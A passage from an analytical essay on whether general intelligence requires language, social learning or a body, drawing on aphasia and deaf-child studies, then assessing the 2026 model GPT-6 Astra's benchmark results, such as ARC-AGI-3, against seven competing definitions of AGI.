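Baldo and colleagues think the case studies tested the wrong patients. Varley's three men had lost most of their grammar, but they could still match a spoken word to its picture about nine times out of ten, so they may have kept enough inner speech to reason with. A better test would use people who can neither understand nor produce meaningful language, and no such patient did well at sorting the cards.

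That criticism is fair, but strokes provide imprecise evidence. In the picture-ordering study, the average injury was more than four times as large in the patients with aphasia. Baldo and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but some areas for reasoning lie close to those for language, and a large injury can easily damage both. Their figures also fit the theory imperfectly. About 14% of the patients with aphasia scored in the impaired range at ordering pictures, compared with 19% at spotting what was missing from a picture, which was supposed to need less reasoning.

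A poor average also can't show that language is necessary, since language might only be useful. One person who reasoned well without any language would show that it isn't necessary. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes an earlier study of 17 people with global aphasia, which severely affects both speaking and understanding. Some had almost normal cognitive abilities, while others were so impaired that rehabilitation was impossible. These results suggest that thought can survive even a severe loss of language, though the two are often impaired together.

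The evidence on false beliefs is mixed too. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, 14 people with a degenerative form of aphasia did worse than healthy people on nonverbal videos about false beliefs. Their ability to repeat complex sentences best predicted their scores, but attention and working memory also mattered, and a degenerative disease may well affect more than language.

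Healthy people provide better evidence that language helps. Many reason worse while repeating nonsense syllables, which interferes with inner speech. Tapping a rhythm disrupts their reasoning much less. The effect isn't universal, since inner speech can hinder some East Asian Americans on certain nonverbal tasks. Baldo and colleagues claim that language supports complex reasoning, but not that it is indispensable.

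So an adult can lose most grammar and remain generally intelligent. The evidence suggests that a person could also remain so after losing all language, but this is less certain.

Fluent language doesn't guarantee good reasoning, even in humans. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have close to typical language despite some intellectual disability, and some brain injuries damage problem-solving but spare language. This is a reason not to infer from conversation alone that a machine is generally intelligent.

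Some philosophers and linguists would say that these patients never lost the language they think in. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner code structured like a language. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, treats the survival of thought in global aphasia as evidence for such a code. If Adams is right, a machine that couldn't converse might still need something like an inner language, which it could have without knowing any English.

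In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull disagrees more directly with Fedorenko and colleagues, arguing that language creates thoughts rather than expressing them. The argument draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory, which are weaker evidence on this question than the fact that some people who have lost their grammar can still calculate.

### Growing up without language

The Psychologist, a British magazine, pointed out that Varley's three men were not born with brain damage. They had language when they learned arithmetic, so learning arithmetic might still depend on language. Evidence on this has to come from people who grew up without language.

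Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with severe hearing loss and had no access to language until she got hearing aids at 32. She grew up in a supportive family, where she did household chores, looked after younger siblings and communicated by pointing and miming. After getting hearing aids, she learned many words but very little grammar.

Chelsea was average or better on several tests, including jigsaw puzzles and copying patterns with coloured blocks. But she consistently scored in the impaired range at putting pictures in order. In a test of visual patterns, she solved every item that required only completing a pattern, and 20% of those that required reasoning about relations. Her parents had left school after the sixth and ninth grades, and both scored in the normal range.

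This suggests that language matters for developing some kinds of reasoning, but Chelsea had also never been to school. Even six years of lessons could considerably change how someone handles a test. Without language, she had missed most of what other people might have told her, so her results can't separate the effect of lacking words to think with from the effect of knowing less.

Fedorenko and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from deaf children who have little or no language for years because their hearing parents don't sign. This deprivation harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning. But people who have gone through it can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and acquire sophisticated knowledge of the world.

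Understanding false beliefs seems to depend more on language. Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, and later pupils made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first group of signers, by then adults, did worse on false-belief tests than younger people who had learned the later version, although the tests required little language. When they were retested two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and their scores had improved. More than twenty years of ordinary social experience had apparently not been enough.

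Grammar is probably not the main thing they lacked. *Mind over grammar* (Siegal, 2001) concludes from studies of deaf children that knowing grammar is not enough for this kind of reasoning, and from studies of aphasia that adults can do it without explicit grammatical knowledge. Conversations about what people think may matter more. This would explain why PH, who had already had decades of such conversations, could pass the tests after losing grammar.

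Turing gave a reason why language might help any learner. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Picking out one rule among a thousand takes at least ten yes-or-no signals, but a single sentence can state the rule. Turing therefore wanted a learning machine to have another channel, such as a symbolic language. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as evidence that education needs only two-way communication, by whatever means.

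His argument applies to what a teacher can convey, not to what a pupil can discover alone. AlphaZero learned chess without a teacher, from the results of its own games. A machine that could observe the world and experiment on it might learn a great deal in the same way.

This evidence suggests that language speeds up the growth of general intelligence in people and that some parts may not develop properly without it. It doesn't suggest that people without language would have no general intelligence. Chelsea could help run a household before she knew any words, which requires learning in a far wider range of domains than a chimpanzee does.

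### Learning from other people

Social skill may be more basic than language, because children have to learn language from someone. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution they had just seen, the children got about 74% right and the apes got about half that.

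Herrmann and colleagues infer that young children are much better than apes at learning from others, but not better at everything. Children can then absorb their culture's knowledge, which eventually puts them far ahead on physical problems too. If so, the breadth of human ability depends less on each person's general learning power than on the ability to use what others have learned, and a person who grew up alone might not be much more general than an ape.

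The experiment supports this account but doesn't prove it. Human experimenters tested all three species, which probably helped the children most on the social problems. Tests at age two and a half also can't show what causes the later gap, because children's brains keep developing. Chelsea lacked language but had a family to watch and imitate, so her case doesn't contradict the account.

Of the four claims, the one about human achievements has the best support, because there is more agreement about it. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue that these achievements depend on "communities of knowledge", in which everyone relies on far more than any individual knows, and that written language made such communities global. They think many animals have some capacity for invention and complex inference, but that none has complex language. Fedorenko and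 colleagues deny that thinking requires language, but think humans probably could not have succeeded as they did without a culture that builds on itself, which language made possible.

People need language to pass on what they have learned because they can't copy parts of their brains. Machines may not need it, because engineers can copy a trained network exactly, so machines could build on each other's knowledge without putting it into words. But a machine without language couldn't read anything people have written, and it would have to rediscover much of what they know or learn it from demonstrations and recordings. This would be an enormous handicap, though mainly a lack of knowledge rather than an inability to learn.

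Social skill and language can also partly replace each other. A child needs social skill to learn from adults, whereas a language model learns from text that nobody addressed to it. A robot with no language might learn carpentry by watching a carpenter. A machine with neither would have to work out nearly everything alone. If Herrmann and colleagues are right, even a learner with human brainpower wouldn't learn much that way in one lifetime, although a machine could have much more time.

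### Showing intelligence without words

Turing chose questions and answers for his test because they can cover almost any field of human endeavour. They are convenient, but we can also recognise intelligence in other ways. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools for catching insects, and octopuses can solve problems, and we can learn this without talking to them. Chelsea showed what she could do by arranging blocks and pictures.

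A mind can show that it is generally intelligent without language, but judging it takes much more work, because every domain needs its own test. The judge will also miss some abilities. Baldo and colleagues write that they couldn't have explained a false-belief test to their most severely affected patients, so they can't tell whether those patients would have passed. Someone judging an unfamiliar machine could easily count a failure against it when nobody had managed to explain the task to it.

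### Language without a body

The opposite case is a system that has language but no body. Chen and colleagues, who argue that current language models are generally intelligent, consider it anthropocentric to require a body. In a passage that Will Conner quotes in a comment on Daily Nous, they argue that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. They add that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

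Hawking's case has the same weakness as the aphasia cases. He could walk and speak normally until he was about 20, so he had learned about the physical world with a working body. His life is excellent evidence that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but no evidence that anything could acquire general intelligence without ever having moved. The alien avoids this problem if it never had a body, but it is imaginary, so our willingness to call it intelligent shows what we mean by the word, not whether such a being could exist.

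Conner makes two further objections. First, Chen and colleagues set out to defend *general* intelligence, but the examples of the alien and a brain in a vat seem to show only that something without a body could be intelligent. Second, serious defenders of embodiment think general intelligence requires a system to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not to have a human body. This is a much better argument for embodiment than the one Chen and colleagues attack, but a system might meet the requirement without limbs. For example, a program that runs experiments on a computer and revises its ideas when they fail is getting feedback of a kind.

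The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad sets a stricter requirement, arguing that manipulating symbols is not enough for having a mind, however well people can interpret the results, and that capacities like those of a robot matter too. This requirement isn't anthropocentric either, since a robot need not look or move like a person. But a system could conceivably learn and solve problems across many domains without having a mind in the sense of having subjective experience.

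An example from French gives some support to Chen and colleagues. A being exactly like us except for having eyes on its knees would experience bicycles, trousers and crowded hallways very differently. A judge could detect this in conversation, but nobody would call the being less intelligent. Having a different body, or perhaps no body, could similarly change a mind's associations without making it less general.

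Daniel Story, also in a comment on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics point out that some of these tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring this is anthropocentric, but their own definition is anthropocentric too. As Story points out, the alien might be intelligent and still lack general intelligence under that definition.

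Chen and colleagues could reply that movement is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for a few exceptions. Neither reply is easy to defend. Moravec estimated that seeing and moving use far more of the brain's power than abstract thought, so it seems arbitrary not to count them as cognition. And if "almost all" can exclude everything people do with their bodies, it could also exclude everything they do with words. The same exception would then cover a robot that could build a house, repair an engine and care for animals but couldn't talk. Chen and colleagues would have to explain why lacking a body is only a minor gap if lacking language is a major one.

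### What each family of definitions must answer

Supporters of a human-matching definition have to say which human abilities are optional, and why. They can justify their choice by a practical purpose, but not by objecting to anthropocentrism, because their standard is human by design. An employer can reasonably require an accountant to use language but not to walk, and might do the opposite for a bricklayer. Supporters have to make a similar decision about social skill. Hendrycks and colleagues give only 2 points out of 100 for understanding what other people believe, whereas researchers at Google DeepMind make social cognition one of their ten faculties.

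Supporters of this definition must also explain what it implies about people. If general intelligence means matching a well-educated adult at nearly everything, then Chelsea never had it, and S.A. and P.R. lost it when they lost their language. Few people would accept that. Supporters can reasonably reply that the definition is only for machines. But then a machine that doesn't meet it may still be generally intelligent in the ordinary sense, just as a helicopter that fails the seagull test can still fly.

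The helicopter example is not a problem for a broad-competence definition, which also allows a general intelligence without language or social skill. Its supporters have to say how much a system can lack and still count as broad. Language is hard to count as one domain among many, because a system without it also couldn't do law, history, teaching or most of politics. Without social skill, a system could still do mathematics and chemistry, but it would struggle to raise a child or settle a quarrel.

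Anyone judging a system's generality needs to distinguish a lack of exposure to language from an inability to learn it. A machine that had spent its life alone in a mine, teaching itself geology and engineering, might know no words and still be very general. If people then spent ten years trying to teach it to talk and it learned nothing, that would be strong evidence of a limit on what it could learn.

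## A worked judgement of GPT-6 Astra under competing definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can also operate a computer, on 3 September 2026. At a briefing before the launch, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He was more definite in an interview quoted by AGI Society: "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, whose company made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, wrote online that AGI had arrived. Neither man defined AGI, so anyone checking the claim has to choose a definition.

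### Learning unfamiliar games

The best evidence for the claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that test how efficiently a player learns. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but is not told what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the player to a physicist, who can find the rules only by acting, watching what happens and revising a guess.

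According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model scores 100% only if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than this baseline.

In March 2026, the best score that ARC Prize had verified was 0.51%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, reached 7.78% in July. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with the "provider adapter". The difference lies mainly in what the model retains as it plays each game through a long series of separate requests. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it has written. With the adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

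| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard set-up with reasoning set to maximum. The adapter runs were also cheaper.

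ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and uses the adapter to find out what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since a person remembers the last move without writing it down. A model in the standard set-up is more like a person with severe amnesia who relies on a notebook. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even in the standard set-up, and Astra often couldn't.

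In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. A typical finisher would beat the median on roughly half the levels, so Astra is clearly better at these games than an ordinary player. That is close to the weak standard of "superhuman". ARC Prize didn't choose the players for their skill at puzzles, and its comparison doesn't cover the best of them.

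Older models also did very well with the right software around them. Zeng and colleagues got 99% on the public games from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 by having them write each game's rules as a program and check the program's predictions against what happened. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% alone and 100% inside an agent system called AVO. Zeng and colleagues built their software with these games in mind, whereas OpenAI states that the settings it changed for Astra don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Astra's result is therefore probably better evidence of general learning ability than the 99% result, but much of it is due to the memory system.

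Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists five later models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that had scored above 96% by 17 November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

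### Mathematics and computer work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which most well-educated adults would score zero. Astra did less well at using a computer, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this directly, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. The OSWorld score covers only tasks that work without internet access and includes credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra fully completed at most 72.6% of the tasks tested.

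OpenAI's table compares Astra with other models, not with people, so we can't infer from Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench that it is worse than an office worker, who might also struggle with the test. The table shows that Astra wasn't the best model at everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, it scored 57.2%, while Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at about the same time, scored 65.0%. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also places Fable 5.1 ahead on programming.

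Reliability is a bigger problem for anyone who wants Astra to work unsupervised. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 reports in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

The drop from 12 hours at 50% success to 70 minutes at 80% is surprisingly steep. If Astra made fatal mistakes at a steady rate, its chance of getting through $t$ hours of work would be $e^{-kt}$. The time for 50% success would then be $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8\approx3.1$ times the time for 80%, which would put the 80% figure at just under four hours. The actual figure of 70 minutes suggests that Astra fails at some fairly short tasks while completing some very long ones. If so, its abilities are uneven even within the kinds of work this measure covers.

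### Seven definitions

The table applies seven definitions to Astra. One is a list of ten tasks from a bet that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made in December 2024. They agree in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

| Definition | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met | Astra doesn't build up lasting knowledge from one task to the next |
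| Outperforming people at most paid work (OpenAI) | Untested | Nobody has compared Astra with workers across most kinds of job |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Met for ARC-AGI-3 games, untested for most other skills | Fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Untested | Nobody can calculate the score, and there is no pass mark |
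| "Minimal AGI" (Legg) | Untested | Nobody has given Astra a broad set of everyday mental tasks alongside typical people |
| The full range of human cognitive abilities (Hassabis) | Not met | People can get better at a job over months, and Astra can't do this by itself |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Untested | No judges have assessed Astra, and there is evidence close to the requirement for only two tasks |

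Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks for ten abilities. They haven't published a score for Astra, but it would probably fall short on storing new memories. GPT-5 scored zero for this, and 虎嗅网 reports that after a game, Astra discards the notation it invented and can't build on it in later tasks. OpenAI has given Astra searchable notes for long programming sessions, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a workaround, as they do with long transcripts. If Astra scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-5 did, its total couldn't exceed 90%.

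The definition based on paid work is harder to judge because OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). The gap between 12 hours and 70 minutes suggests that Astra would fall short, because few employers would keep someone who failed one short assignment in five. Much paid work is also physical, so a system without a body would have to outperform people at nearly all the rest.

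Financial markets provide an indirect test. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Roytburg (2026) interviewed for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add about one point to real interest rates (rates after inflation). These rates should jump if investors think machines are about to take over most work, but they hardly moved when Astra was released. This is decent evidence about what investors expect but weaker evidence about Astra's abilities, since companies can take years to make use of a new technology.

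Astra has its best claim to general intelligence under definitions based on efficient learning. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency requirement in ARC-AGI-3, if efficiency is measured by actions. But the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI. The result is also very different if efficiency is measured by energy. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, which would be nearly $19 a game even if the run had covered a thousand games.

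Chollet's measure also counts what a learner knew before it started. The games are meant to require only basic knowledge that everyone has, such as the idea of an object, but Astra knew far more than that. The AI researcher Joscha Bach complained to Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet first. That is a fair objection to calling Astra an efficient learner over its whole history, but it doesn't explain the result on the games, because Astra couldn't have read the rules of an unpublished game online.

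ARC-AGI-3 is a little like a small test of universal intelligence, because an agent enters an unknown environment and has to discover what earns a reward. But people designed the games for human players, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment, so a high score on the games is weak evidence of how an agent would do in the others. Even an exact universal intelligence score would only rank Astra against other agents, because the scale has no threshold.

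Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental task people can typically do. This is a much lower bar than matching the greatest scientists. Software that kept good notes might be allowed to use them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". One or two such failures wouldn't matter much, but a long list would rule out minimal AGI. A fairly cheap test would be to give several hundred everyday problems to Astra and to a random sample of adults.

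Hassabis's definition requires a machine to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do, which includes learning a trade and improving at it for years. The table therefore lists it as "not met", although that could change if developers solved the problem of lasting memory. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is hardly a criticism under a definition that only requires matching humans. The second matters more, because Hassabis's definition includes what inventive people can do.

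The ten tasks in the bet vary widely in difficulty. Some are within reach of ordinary adults, such as following a new film well enough to know when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel, or learning almost any video game within hours. Writing sound legal briefs or 10,000 lines of bug-free code takes an expert. Three other tasks are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The last two are writing obituaries of newspaper quality and converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Anyone who fails all three prize-level tasks can complete at most seven of the ten, so ordinary competence isn't enough to win the bet.

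Astra's results come close to two of the tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 games are new video games, though much simpler than most. OpenAI also used Astra to convert one very difficult proof into checkable form, but the bet requires success on 20 such proofs out of 20. OpenAI reports that Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best of 240. This is real research, but it probably wouldn't count as a paradigm-shifting discovery made with little human involvement. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks.

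### The argument that language models already qualify

Seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models were already generally intelligent. They start from how people judge one another. We infer that a colleague understands from conversation and from how they handle problems, without looking inside their head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

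Erika Johnson of their university explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the second is expert work, such as gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, which is more than we demand of most people before calling them intelligent. AI has since made progress on the third. Faisal mentions OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude.

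Chen and colleagues also reject requirements that no person could meet. People make mistakes, and nobody masters every subject, so a machine shouldn't have to be perfect or universal either. Their conclusion is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

This part of the argument is convincing. Many objections to machine intelligence would also disqualify most people. It is harder to settle whether the evidence is as good for machines as it is for people, and most published replies dispute that it is.

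In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation we have. But engineers built language models, and we know that they work by statistically optimising word prediction. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without supposing that they understand anything. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

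That demand is too strong. The mechanism of any computer program fully accounts for what the program does, so no program could ever meet it, although Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle. By the same rule, if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would have to conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Knowing that a model learned by predicting words also doesn't tell us how it solves a new geometry problem. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

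Vannacci is right about the narrower claim that the same behaviour can be better evidence in one case than in another. An answer that a model could have copied from its training text is weaker evidence than the same answer from a person who has never seen it. The remedy is to use problems that are new to the model, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

Another dispute is about errors. When critics complain that language models make things up, Chen and colleagues reply that people also confidently state false memories. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, answers that the models make quite different mistakes from people. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually say where their own knowledge runs out, while a model's errors are less predictable. OpenAI reports that Astra made errors in 4.2% of an internal test for invented claims, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large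 improvement, but an error rate doesn't indicate which answers to doubt.

Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly. Chen and colleagues had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. A more direct reply is that nobody told Astra how to win its games, so it had to work out what to aim for in each one and change its plans when they failed. These goals are modest, and somebody had to start the game, but they count against the claim that a language model can't form any goals in a new situation.

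Another objection came from a reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, who asked what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, since GPT-4, GPT-5 and two separate conversations with GPT-5 are all just electrical activity that companies have divided into products. A judge has to state what counts as the system, but can do so, and the objection therefore doesn't refute Chen and colleagues. Astra with its hidden reasoning preserved and Astra with only its notes are different systems for this purpose, and their scores differed by 37 points.

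Another reader thought the comparison unfair because a model has far more memory, data and energy than a person. The reader likened it to firing a cannonball and claiming to have achieved flight. Those resources matter when judging how efficiently a system learns, but much less when judging how many kinds of problem it can solve. The cannonball is a poor comparison for the second question because it can't steer.

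A third reply was that models are trained only on what people write down. Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, apparently because judges' written opinions leave out some of their real reasons. This is a plausible limit on models that learn only from text, and it could affect many jobs in which people rely on things they never write down.

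Chen and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about lasting memory. David Duffy, another Daily Nous commenter, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that severely damages memory, and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. Most people would probably agree about a patient who could still discuss history, repair a radio and comfort a friend. But we would also say that the patient had lost much of the ability to learn, and learning is half of what general intelligence is supposed to be. Astra can therefore count as generally intelligent but seriously impaired on a broad-competence definition, while the impairment alone is enough for it to fail the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues.

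If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI had already arrived by February 2026, so Huang and Brockman were late and Astra was only a better AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates it even earlier, to the first large language models. The claim that AGI arrived *with* Astra needs a definition that Astra meets and earlier models don't. The best candidate is efficiency at learning new games, but older models came close even by that measure when they had suitable software.

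### Keeping the system and the definition fixed

A few days after the two claims, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A different, more capable model inside OpenAI found the proof, and Astra only helped to put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society distinguishes between the two models, and its table similarly marks the evidence on the Turing test as coming from earlier GPT models. Nobody had built a single system that combined the internal model's discovery, GPT-4.5's success at conversation and Astra's skill at games, so a judge should not treat them as the achievements of one system.

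The same mistake can make Astra look worse than it is. Halperin told Roytburg that the models had "absolutely" not achieved AGI, and described spending three hours supervising an AI while it moved his old playlists to a new music service, but that AI was GPT-5.6, not Astra. 虎嗅网 mentions a shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in four months under AI management, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily. This is a useful warning about handing a business to an AI, but it is evidence against Astra only if Astra managed the shop.

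Comparisons between two models can also mislead if their set-ups differ. OpenAI's table lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's settings, but only Astra had the adapter. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8% in two months.

Changing the definition partway through is harder to notice. In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he conceded that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. In September he again announced that AGI had arrived, this time without mentioning the app. The two claims are consistent only if he had changed what he meant by AGI.

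Critics do this too. Roytburg presents the ten tasks as a concrete version of the educated-adult definition, but very few educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the educated-adult definition and then turned to the harder list when Huang made his claim. The accusation is partly unfair, since Marcus and Brundage published their list in 2024, before that definition existed and long before Astra. But Forrester is right that failing the ten tasks wouldn't show that Astra falls short of an educated adult.

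Chen and Hendrycks could agree on every one of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because only one of them requires a machine to retain what it learns from one week to the next. This weakens 虎嗅网's argument that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived because people would stop arguing if a machine had reached it.
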